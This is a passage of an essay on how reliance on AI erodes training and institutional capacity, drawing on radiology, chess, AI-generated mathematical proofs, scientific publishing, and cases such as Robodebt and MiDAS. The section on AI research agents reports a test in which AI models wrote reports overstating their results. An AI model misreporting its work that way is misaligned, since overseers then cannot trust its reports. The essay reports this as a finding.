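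Fewer students are also starting doctorates in the United States, but mainly for reasons that have little to do with AI. *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026) reports National Science Foundation figures showing that the number of people starting full-time graduate study in science, engineering and health fell by about 10 percent from 2024 to 2025. Among students on temporary visas, new doctoral enrolments fell by 16.2 percent and new master's enrolments by 32.5 percent, after the Trump administration restricted visas. The total number of doctoral students still rose by 1 percent to a record 315,100, but this total changes slowly because most of these students enrolled in earlier years.

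Funders might eventually cut doctoral places because of AI. The cosmologist Trotta (2026) warns in *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* that universities could replace PhD fellowships with much cheaper credits for running AI agents. Trotta gives no example of a funder that has done so, but funders do have an incentive to. AI credits would pay for research now without also training a scientist for the future, as a fellowship does.

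Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fellowship costs $200,000 and an AI could do the same research for $20,000. The funder would pay $180,000 for the training alone. That might still be a good use of the money, but somebody would have to argue for it. In the past, funders got the training as a by-product of research they wanted anyway.

At least one health employer has used AI as a reason to spend more on training. The University of California, San Francisco pays the $15,000 training cost for each employee who joins an 18-month course in medical imaging. Jones (2026) argues in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that AI "may be eliminating the way in" to such jobs by taking the routine work beginners used to learn from, so preparation has to start earlier. Jones works on these programmes for the university, which also has a more immediate reason to train people,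 because the region has about 600 fewer imaging technologists than is usual for a labour market of its size.

### Radiology after Hinton's advice

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). An American who started medical school that year would have finished training as a radiologist in about 2025 or 2026, when, by Hinton's forecast, radiologists would no longer be needed.

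In fact, she would have had her choice of jobs. The country has about 10 percent more radiologists than a decade ago, and they earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent from the year before. In May 2026 a recruiting site counted 7,469 open positions. Hinton has since said that he was talking only about image analysis, and CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that he admitted speaking too broadly.

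Hospitals have kept adding training posts. The table adds up the yearly figures for diagnostic and interventional radiology from AuntMinnie (2026), a radiology news site, and omits a few dozen posts in smaller categories.

| Year | Training posts offered | Posts filled | Posts left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,297 | 1,296 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1,325 | 1,323 | 2 |
| 2024 | 1,350 | 1,343 | 7 |
| 2025 | 1,410 | 1,388 | 22 |
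| 2026 | 1,477 | 1,442 | 35 |

Applications to diagnostic radiology fell by 15.5 percent from 2023 to 2026, according to APDR, the association of American radiology programme directors. The number of applicants to all specialties fell by only about 2 percent, so a general shortage of applicants explains little of the drop. Francis Deng, a radiologist quoted in RT Medical's *U.S. Radiology Training Programs Offer More Positions Than Ever* (2026), thinks uncertainty about AI may be part of the reason, but points out that interest in the specialty has always gone up and down.

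Surveys suggest that AI puts some medical students off radiology. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* reports that, of 101 medical students in São Paulo, 26 had considered radiology and 11 of those had dropped the idea because of AI. In *Attitudes and perceptions of Thai medical students regarding artificial intelligence in radiology*, about 28 percent said AI made them less likely to consider the field. But in *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, only 10 percent of 281 students said AI would change their choice of specialty, and 57 percent said it would not. The students were stating their intentions, and if one drops radiology, another who wanted the place may take it.

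That is roughly what happened in the United States. Radiology programmes had more applicants than posts, so they could lose many applicants and still train more radiologists each year. A less popular specialty would not have had surplus applicants.

Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a free AI model that in 2017 detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Demand for radiologists still held up, for several reasons. Reading images is only part of their job; they also advise other doctors, and some carry out procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Doctors also ordered more scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI made imaging faster and cheaper.

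By APDR's figures, American programmes filled about 9,100 posts in diagnostic radiology between 2018 and 2025. If they had followed the advice and closed, the country would be short of all those doctors, and a programme that reopened today would produce its first radiologist in 2031 or later. Even when programmes stay open, the supply of radiologists responds slowly to an increase in training posts. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, training posts grew by 33 percent from 2010 to 2025, but the number of practising radiologists had grown by only 12 percent by 2022.

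Radiology gives people a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about when a profession will end. It is weaker evidence about what happens once such a forecast comes true, because no AI has yet taken over a radiologist's whole job. Much of the demand for radiologists also depends on rules about who must sign the report, and a government could change those rules much faster than a medical school could train a new generation.

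### Chess and Go

In chess and Go, machines did overtake people completely. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. People kept playing. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, though the pandemic and a popular television series contributed a lot to that growth. Go has had no comparable boom, and Lee retired in 2019, saying AI was an opponent nobody could defeat.

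Professional Go players also got better. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made since 1950. The quality of their decisions had hardly changed for decades, but it improved soon after AlphaGo's victory, and players tried more moves that nobody had played before. Some of the improvement may be memorisation, since Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found the largest gains early in the game, where a program's moves are easiest to copy.

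Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka found that early chess computers helped players who had few human training partners. This is encouraging for Ide's novices, who might learn from a machine when no good mentor will hire them.

But chess players still have a reason to learn, which many workers may not. Tournaments ban computer help, so a player who lets a program do her thinking at home will lose when she has to play without it. Spectators want to watch people, so a grandmaster's income doesn't depend on playing better than a phone. In terms of the training example, the chance that people would still need her barely changed when machines became better at chess than she was.

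A patient mostly wants the right diagnosis, whoever makes it. Correspondence chess is the closest chess comes to this kind of work. Players have days to choose each move, and the international federation allows them to use computers. The programs are now so strong that people can add very little, and almost every game in recent world championship finals has ended in a draw.

Some occupations that people valued only for their results have disappeared. Until the middle of the twentieth century, observatories and engineering firms employed people called computers, who did long calculations by hand. Once machines could do this work faster and more cheaply, employers stopped hiring and training people for it. Few people miss the occupation, and engineers still learn enough mathematics to notice when a result looks wrong.

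Medicine and research are somewhere between the two. Some patients will want a human doctor even if the AI is better, and many scientists would go on doing research for its own sake. Unlike someone playing chess, though, a scientist may need a laboratory and a salary, which usually come from people who want results. And hardly anyone would spend ten years learning to read mammograms just for enjoyment.

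## Science: having the answer without understanding it

Governments and companies pay scientists mainly for results, such as a proof or a drug that works. Research also produces an understanding of why a result holds and what else follows from it, and it trains people to do more research. Funders used to get all three together, because somebody had to understand a problem to solve it and usually became a better scientist along the way.

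A failed attempt at a proof can still build understanding. One case of Fermat's Last Theorem is that two cubes of positive whole numbers never add up to another cube. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026), himself a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, recalls trying to prove the theorem at about age 11. He wrote down the cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125) and took the differences between neighbours (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), which rise by 6 each time. He found that repeatedly taking differences of other powers also ends in a constant. None of this proved the theorem, but when his teachers later covered difference sequences, he understood them much better because of it. If an AI had given him a proof at 11, he would have had the result but might never have explored these patterns.

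An AI that proves theorems can replace people as a source of results. It can add to human understanding if it explains its work well and somebody studies the explanation. But it trains new researchers only if people use it to learn.

How much a lack of understanding matters depends on why people wanted the research. Aspirin relieved headaches for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Mathematicians care more about the explanation. The topologist William Thurston wrote in 1994, "What we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026).

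### Chiang's interpreters

Chiang's (2000) short story *Catching Crumbs from the Table* is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that last received a report of original research 25 years ago. Genetically altered "metahumans" now make all the discoveries and share them by a direct neural link that ordinary brains can't use. The journals print translations, which puzzle even the most brilliant human readers.

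Some scientists have left the field, and the rest have become interpreters. They decipher old metahuman papers and take devices apart to see how they work. One group uses a neutrino detector to study a metahuman laboratory under the Gobi Desert, but the detector is also a metahuman device that nobody understands. Critics compare this work to Native Americans researching bronze smelting when European steel tools were already available. The editor replies that interpretation still adds to human knowledge, and that people may spot uses that metahumans overlook because they don't share our concerns.

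In the story, people get plenty of results but understand them late and only in part. Among their successes, the interpreters count deciphering publications that are ten years old. Scientists are still trained, but to read discoveries rather than make them. The editor ends by reminding readers that they are no less intelligent than the people who invented the technology behind metahumans. Those inventors, however, had practice making discoveries, which the interpreters lack.

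Real scientists have an advantage over Chiang's because anyone can ask an AI to explain a step again in simpler terms, while his metahumans have little interest in explaining themselves. Nobody has shown that any AI discovery so far is beyond human comprehension, either. But real interpreters would need a salary from someone who already has the result, whereas Chiang's live in an economy of abundance and don't seem to worry about funding.

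### The proofs of autumn 2026

Mathematics is the first science in which having answers without understanding them has become a practical problem. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recounts that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. The problem asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, for example by predicting infinite speeds. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the company released 377 more results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

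On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread out, and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after volunteers had confirmed that the code states the right theorem and several independently written programs had accepted the proof.

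Alpöge didn't release a version of the proof in ordinary mathematical prose. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he first said that version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he had inflated the number as a joke and that it was really 60,000. At 20 pages a day, reading it would take more than eight years. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true."

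The result is still useful. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and they can now drop that assumption without reading the proof.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page draft of a proof he had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Landymore reports that the news from Anthropic forced Masullo to release it early. It came out a year ahead of plan, according to Torres, and about eight hours later readers using AI models had found problems in it. Mathematicians trusted the AI's proof even though they couldn't follow it, and had reason to doubt Masullo's, which they could follow.

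How well people understand an AI proof depends partly on how its authors work. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A proof about frictionless fluids ranked first, and Alpöge and two colleagues had written it up for people to read. A new Navier–Stokes result ranked second. Its general strategy was clear, but its write-up needed more work. The Riemann proof ranked last. For some related results in September, the authors had spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments, and one of them explained the main ideas to Tao over the phone.

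Mathematicians have since made quick progress on the Riemann proof. By 2 December, one had simplified it, another had written an exposition, and Holtz (2026) had built on both to give a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, though it leaves one necessary bound unproved. So an unreadable proof need not stay unreadable for long. But these mathematicians learned number theory before an AI could do it for them, so we can't infer from their success whether the next generation could do the same.

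There may also be less to learn from the proof than people hoped. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, says that as far as mathematicians can tell so far, it needed no new kind of mathematics, and compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search in chess. Zador is not a mathematician, and it is too early to be sure.

Ordinary mathematical work is changing too. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI. Those contributions could be anything from polishing the English to supplying the main idea, and the figure misses authors who don't disclose. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes manually reviewing a week of new papers in two fields and writing to some of the authors about their responsibility to report their methods.

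### The medallists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medalists issued a declaration, which one of them, Terence Tao, published on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that AI companies treat solving them as the goal, when for mathematicians it was a means to "conceptual understanding and insight".

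In the past, a mathematician who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new idea, and others then spent years simplifying it until it could go into a textbook. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, has few uses itself, but number theorists have relied on Andrew Wiles's methods ever since he proved it. The medallists fear that AI will produce true statements faster than people can absorb them, and that the "human transmission chain" between mathematicians will break. They also point out that supervisors often choose problems for students mainly to develop the students' skills.

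In a post a few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) had described how this might happen. He wrote that solving the Navier–Stokes problem would hardly change weather forecasting, because engineers already know how far they can trust their simulations of fluids. The problem was valuable for the advances people would make while working on it, and an AI solution could prevent those advances. This is probably in large part because mathematicians win jobs and prizes for being first, so few of them will spend five years looking for a more enlightening proof of something already proved. McBurnett quotes a lecture in which Tao called for giving less weight to being first and more to digesting proofs. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) similarly wants universities to credit good new explanations the way they have credited proofs of open problems.

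Beginners have the same problem on a smaller scale. Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, told the Korean news site iNews24 that students learn by getting stuck on exercises and finding their own way through. A chatbot immediately gives them one answer, so they don't see that there were several ways to solve the exercise.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gives perhaps the best reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that mathematicians have always used theorems they don't fully understand, so a verified machine proof gives them another tool. Some human proofs are already too long for anyone to take in, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Having to interpret AI proofs may even be useful, because it makes mathematicians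 decide what is worth understanding. He adds that finding longitude at sea was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody minds that satellite navigation now does it without requiring any skill from us.

The medallists would also have a hard time justifying a delay. Keeping a theorem from people who could use it, so that mathematicians can practise, would be a little like keeping a correct diagnosis from a patient so that a junior doctor can try first. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász says he wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but sees no reason to preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working.

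Nguyen's argument depends, though, on enough people understanding what the rest don't, as his own examples show. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the classification of finite simple groups, over more than 10,000 pages, and very few people ever knew the whole of it. Some of those mathematicians have since spent decades writing a shorter version, partly because they feared the knowledge would die with them. A proof in Lean is safer because a computer can recheck it at any time, but the computer can't restore lost understanding. Similarly, sailors can forget how to find their longitude because engineers still know how navigation satellites work, including how to correct their clocks for relativity. The medallists worry that there will soon be too few people with this kind of understanding.

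Gowers agrees with the medallists that mathematics is in crisis, but he didn't sign. He writes that many mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that end, and he doesn't want to tell them that their temperament is wrong. These mathematicians may have the most to lose, because an AI that solves a problem first removes their reason for trying to understand it. His own research group at Cambridge has lost one of its main reasons for its work in a similar way. It was trying to teach computers to prove theorems by working out how people do it, but language models learned to prove theorems without those insights. Gowers still thinks the work is worth doing.

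### Scientists publish more, fields narrow

In the natural sciences, AI has mostly been a tool for analysing data. The largest study of its effects, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, later published in *Nature*), covers 41.3 million papers. The researchers trained a language model to identify from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI methods, from early machine learning to generative AI. Experts checked a sample of its decisions.

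Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. Using AI therefore looks like an easy decision for an individual scientist.

The researchers then measured how wide a range of topics the papers covered. They represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and compared how much of it samples of AI papers covered with how much samples of non-AI papers covered. The AI papers covered 4.63 percent less. The researchers attribute this to AI working best where data is plentiful, which draws scientists who use it to the same well-studied areas. Scientists whose papers cited the same AI paper also engaged with one another's work 22 percent less than those whose papers cited the same non-AI paper.

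AI papers had smaller teams too, and most of the missing people were beginners:

| Average number per paper | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior scientists | 2.89 | 1.99 | −31% |
| Established scientists | 4.01 | 3.58 | −11% |
| Whole team | 6.90 | 5.57 | −19% |

This was an observational study, so we can't conclude that AI caused all of these differences. Scientists who took up AI early may already have been more ambitious or better funded, and data analysis may need fewer people than laboratory work whether or not anyone uses AI. The narrowing is also modest. The study compared the range of topics in similar numbers of papers, so if AI users write three times as many, the total range could still grow. And nearly all these papers predate AI agents that can carry out a project by themselves.

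*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) is more encouraging. It finds that research using AI tends to be more novel, both in what it studies and in how it combines existing ideas, and that other scientists cite it more. The link between AI use and novelty in what scientists study was strong when they adapted AI to their own field instead of using an off-the-shelf tool. Fields could still be narrowing, since each paper can contain something new while more papers concentrate on the same areas.

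The figures on teams probably matter most for the reliance problem. Smaller teams that publish more are good for results, but junior scientists usually learn by working in a team. If AI projects have room for two juniors where others have three, fewer people learn from each project. The total number of juniors may not fall if teams produce enough extra papers, but each junior might then spend less time on each project.

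### Illusions of understanding

Nobody thinks they understand the full Riemann proof, but in other sciences people may not notice what they don't understand. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argue this in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They looked at scientists' proposals to use AI to summarise the literature, stand in for human participants in experiments, analyse datasets too large for people, and judge other scientists' work. In each role, they argue, AI could leave scientists thinking they know more than they do.

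They describe three such illusions. A scientist who can get accurate predictions from an AI model may believe she can explain the thing it predicts. Psychologists have found a similar effect with everyday objects, where people think they understand how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. A whole field may also believe it is exploring every promising hypothesis when it is exploring only the ones that AI tools can test. For instance, a psychologist who replaces her volunteers with simulated ones can ask them about anything people have written about, but she can't observe how they behave in a crowded room. Finally, scientists may treat an AI as neutral when it reflects the views of those who built it and wrote its training data. If most of a field uses the same few systems, fewer people with different views are left to notice this bias.

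Mathematics already has an example of the first illusion. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution as a written proof and as a computer-checked Lean proof. Torres reports that Alexander Bastounis and two colleagues compared the two and found that they don't correspond. The theorem can still be true, since the Lean proof doesn't depend on the written one. But someone who worked through the written proof and relied on the computer's check would have been wrong to think she understood the proof the computer had checked.

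The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). The number of scientific papers has grown enormously over the past century, but by many measures progress has not kept pace. They think progress is limited by something other than the number of papers, such as the time people need to absorb new ideas, so producing more papers could make things worse. They also worry that AI could prolong the use of a bad theory by making it predict well. Ancient astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' positions fairly accurately by adding extra circles to their orbits. If AI had helped them add more circles, they might have had even less reason to look for a better theory.

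Scientists have good answers to some of these concerns. They have always relied on work they don't understand, such as a colleague's statistics or the electronics in a microscope, and science would hardly advance if everyone had to understand everything. A result they can't explain can also help them understand something else. AlphaFold gives biologists no simple theory of how proteins fold, but they use its predictions to work out what the proteins do. AI may also ease the bottleneck by helping people read and check papers, as it did with Masullo's draft. And accurate predictions don't always protect a bad theory. Johannes Kepler gave up circular orbits because careful observations showed a small error in the best predictions he could get from such orbits.

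Messeri and Crockett also warned of these illusions without measuring them, so nobody knows how common they are among working scientists. Finding out would be fairly easy. Researchers could ask scientists to rate how well they understand one of their own AI-assisted results, then ask them to explain it without the AI or predict what would happen if one condition changed. They could compare the answers with those of scientists who did similar work by hand.

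### How far AI can replace a researcher

A famous open problem is an unusually convenient task for AI, so the proofs are weak evidence that it can already do without researchers. Somebody has already stated the question exactly, researchers agree that it matters, and a computer can check the answer. In most research, people also have to choose the question, design a fair test and notice when a result is too good to be true.

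AI does much worse at open-ended research than at engineering. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the scientists who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, ran a similar test for *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores don't show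 that they could have invented it.

These are only a few tasks, all in AI research, and such limits may not last. Zador recalls that in October 2026 Tao said on a podcast that the Riemann hypothesis was still beyond AI, and predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge released the proof five weeks later. But Alpöge had spent months guiding Claude with expert knowledge, whereas most of OpenAI's October results took a single prompt. At least for now, some of the most valuable AI research needs an expert to guide it, and somebody has to catch the overstated reports.

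AI agents are at an awkward stage for training scientists. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents could do the engineering but could not produce a result that experienced scientists would accept. In many laboratories, doctoral students do this engineering and learn from it, and scientists usually learn to judge results by spending years on such work. A laboratory can therefore save money by replacing its students with agents while it still depends completely on its senior staff to judge results.

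If AI soon replaced the senior staff too, research would keep producing results even though no one new was learning to do it. The results would be at risk if that took much longer. As a made-up example, suppose scientists work for 30 years after training and their ages are evenly spread. Suppose also that their field stops training people in 2027, when it can't know how soon AI will be able to do all its research. If AI can do so by 2030, a tenth of the scientists will have retired by then. If it takes until 2042, half will have retired, and for those 15 years the field will have had fewer and fewer people to choose its questions and catch the AI's mistakes.

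Students might learn to judge research another way, just as engineers still learn to spot a wrong result without doing long calculations by hand. A student with a team of agents could run twenty experiments in the time one used to take, see more of them fail, and perhaps develop good judgment sooner. The finding that AI users reached leadership 1.37 years early would fit this, though they may also have done so because they had fewer people to lead. Nobody has yet followed doctoral students trained this way for long enough to find out.

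Doctoral rules make this harder. A supervisor tries to choose an unsolved problem that a beginner could solve in about three years. AI will probably solve many such problems before it can replace the supervisor. A student could learn just as much by solving one of them again herself, but universities generally award doctorates for original results, so she would have to find another problem.

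## Government and other institutions: how an organisation loses the ability to decide

Universities award doctorates for original results because, until recently, producing one was good evidence that a student could do research. A university can change that rule sensibly only if somebody remembers why it exists. Such knowledge is part of institutional capacity, which is an organisation's ability to understand its own work, take decisions and carry them out.

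An organisation's ability to decide also depends on its routines, its records and its staff's authority to overrule a system, and it can lose all of these while every employee remains competent. Suppose a transport agency inspects one bridge twice as often as the others because an engineer once found that a repair crew had used poor steel. The engineer retires, and the agency moves to new software that keeps only ten years of records. An AI that plans inspections then puts the bridge back on the normal schedule because nothing on file justifies the extra visits. Every engineer could still find a crack in the bridge, but none of them knows about the poor steel. If one of them becomes suspicious anyway, she may find that nobody below the director can change the schedule.

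*Implementation of Automation as Distributed Cognition in Knowledge Work Organizations* (2019) treats an organisation's knowledge as spread across its people and its automated systems, which implies that an organisation can lose knowledge by switching off one of those systems.

### The accountants who lost their software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) studies a Finnish company of almost 1,000 people that keeps accounts for other businesses. Part of its work is recording depreciation, the loss in value of buildings and machines as they age. Finnish rules let a business record different amounts of depreciation in its accounts and on its tax return, so accountants have to track the difference year after year. Small mismatches add up and become very hard to trace.

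Specialised software did this work. It wasn't AI, but it calculated the amounts, filled in the tax forms and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The 2018 paper says the firm used it for more than a decade. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on the same firm, dates its use from 2008 to 2015.

The firm had partly foreseen the danger. It made one accountant responsible for attending outside training and passing on the lessons to the others. But managers didn't require the others to train or test what they knew, and one accountant recalled not paying attention in the internal sessions because the software would apply any new rules anyway. The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely asked it to. One of them pasted its suggested answers into replies to the tax office. The firm's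 expertise ended up with a single employee and the software's supplier.

Nobody noticed, because neither the tax office nor the auditors complained. In 2015 managers replaced the software with a general accounting system to standardise the firm's IT. The accountants could no longer list everything the old software had done, so they couldn't ask for all of it in the new one. One omission was the allocation of depreciation differences, which somebody had taken for a "luxury feature". The employee who held the expertise was unhappy with the change and left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why figures didn't match, and the accountants discovered that nobody had been making the allocations.

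People forgetting what they knew explains only part of this. One of the accountants had never done the work by hand, so she couldn't have forgotten how. The head of the unit knew the subject well, but she hadn't realised that her staff didn't. When she asked where a number in a tax report came from, an accountant told her it came from the software's report.

To recover, the firm paid the old supplier's consultants to sort out the hardest cases. The accountants worked backwards from old reports to see how the software had reached its figures. They also studied the tax rules and wrote manuals, and managers made training compulsory. By the middle of 2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The firm was fortunate that the old software still opened, that its supplier still employed experts and that the tax office spotted the errors fairly quickly. A government department would find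 it much harder to recover if its supplier had closed or if its mistakes took ten years to show.

This evidence comes from one firm, and only three of the people interviewed for the 2018 paper had used both systems. The accountants also didn't want their old skills back. They asked managers to automate the work again, and their team leader complained that doing it by hand consumed the profits. The firm's only real mistake may have been to withdraw the software without finding out what it did. But its accountants were legally responsible for the tax reports even in the years when they couldn't have said whether the reports were right.

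### Robodebt and MiDAS

Australia's Robodebt scheme is probably the best-known failure of automated decision-making in government. Australian welfare payments depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported with their tax records. If someone didn't explain a discrepancy, the department took the income their employer had declared and spread it evenly over the period.

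Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. Her $26,000 for the year averages $1,000 a fortnight. The system would count that $1,000 as unreported income in every fortnight she was on benefits, and would send her a demand for repayment.

Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, asking employers for exact pay records. The new scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments, according to the Royal Commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. At the old pace, staff would have needed 43 years to review them all. Annette Musolino, formerly the department's chief lawyer, testified that the step of getting payslips from employers "had been removed" (quoted in Public Spectrum's *Robodebt scheme not reviewed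 due to 'stretched resources'*).

We can separate lost capacity from bad policy by asking whether a department with all its old abilities would have done the same thing. In this case, the department still had most of those abilities and did it anyway. In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later didn't mention averaging and included a false claim that the department would not change how it assessed income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing that proposal, and that another had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Ombudsman then found that the scheme complied with the law, and it ran for two more years. The Commission cleared four other people of corruption.

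The officials weren't short of skill either. An inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission described the officials it investigated as "highly experienced", but found that many had focused on saving money and ignored the risks. Junior staff also raised concerns. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director who had reservations in 2014 about the lack of testing.

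Still, Robodebt did damage the department's capacity. Once the system could raise a debt without an officer reading the file, hardly anyone could notice that the debt was wrong, and those who did had no power to stop it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a college to train welfare staff. According to The Canberra Times' *Send service delivery bosses to the front line, robodebt royal commission says*, the idea came from an academy the welfare agency used to have. So some of the training had gone, though we can't tell whether better-trained staff would have changed the outcome.

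The loss of capacity is easier to see in Michigan. In 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that decided whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. A law professor who helped the accused told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS had replaced human adjudicators. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that it wrongly accused about 40,000 people in two years, and that some of them lost their homes. The agency could still accuse people and take their money, but when lawyers challenged the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for them.

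The often-quoted 93 percent error rate for MiDAS comes from a review of only some of the 53,633 cases the system flagged (Michigan Public's *State review* (2016)). By May 2017, the agency had reversed 47.5 percent of the cases it had reviewed from another batch of about 28,000 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)). A federal appeals court later cited fuller figures, in which about 85 percent of the 40,195 findings made by the system alone were wrong, compared with about 44 percent of the 22,589 where staff had some involvement. Human involvement may have helped, or staff may have seen different kinds of cases, but an agency whose fraud findings are wrong 44 percent of the time doesn't have much control over its decisions.

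Michigan recovered its capacity faster than the Finnish firm did. According to the Associated Press (2017), staff began investigating fraud themselves again in August 2015, and the state later required human verification by law. The agency presumably still had people who knew how to investigate, or could hire them, which might not have been true after twenty years of automation.

### Consultants as a precedent

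Governments have been handing analysis to management consultants for decades. In 2023–24 the British public sector spent more than £3 billion on them, according to the University of Bristol's *Rethinking the governance of external consultancy in the public sector*. Critics argue that this leaves the state less capable, because officials don't learn to do difficult work when consultants do it for them. Theodore Agnew, then a Cabinet Office minister, complained in 2020 that relying on consultants "infantilises the civil service" by giving its brightest people less chance to work on the hardest problems. Ide makes a similar argument about novices who lose the work they would have learned from.

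The evidence is weaker than the critics' confidence suggests. The University of Technology Sydney's *The case against outsourcing* cites a six-year study of 125 British hospitals that found consultants had a negative effect. But hospitals in trouble may hire more consultants, and a hospital can become less efficient without losing any expertise. Andrew Sturdy, who studies the consulting industry, writes for 360info that hollowing out is the dominant explanation for governments' use of consultants, but that it doesn't explain why they have chosen the most expensive option for so long. He also points to the big firms' prestige and close ties to officials.

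A shortage of skills may also lead government to hire consultants. Emma Carroll, an analyst of the consulting industry, said in City AM's *Why Labour can't kick Whitehall's consultancy habit* that much of the spending on consultants goes on complex work where the public sector is already short of talent. In a survey for the National Audit Office's *Government lacks a clear picture on how much it spends on consultants*, 86 percent of respondents said consultants made a valuable contribution, especially on specific problems that needed expertise the civil service lacked. The auditors nevertheless warned that hiring consultants unnecessarily could stop government from building its own skills.

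Both accounts could be true. A department that lacks economists hires consultants, and then has less reason to recruit economists. To measure this effect, researchers would need to know which skills departments had before and after hiring consultants. The British government doesn't even have consistent figures for what it spends on consultants. A senior official told a House of Commons committee that the civil service was producing multi-year plans for the skills it needs "for the first time".

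AI could weaken a department's skills more than consultants do because it costs so much less. A department has to justify paying a consultancy a million pounds, so it does most routine analysis itself, and its junior staff learn from that. It doesn't have to justify asking an AI, so it could hand over the routine analysis too. A government that wants work back in house can now hire people trained by consultancies, but there may be nobody to hire if AI does the consultancies' analysis as well. Computer Weekly reports that the Cabinet Office is looking into whether AI could do some of the consultants' work, but doesn't expect it to replace them completely.

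### How officials and judges use AI

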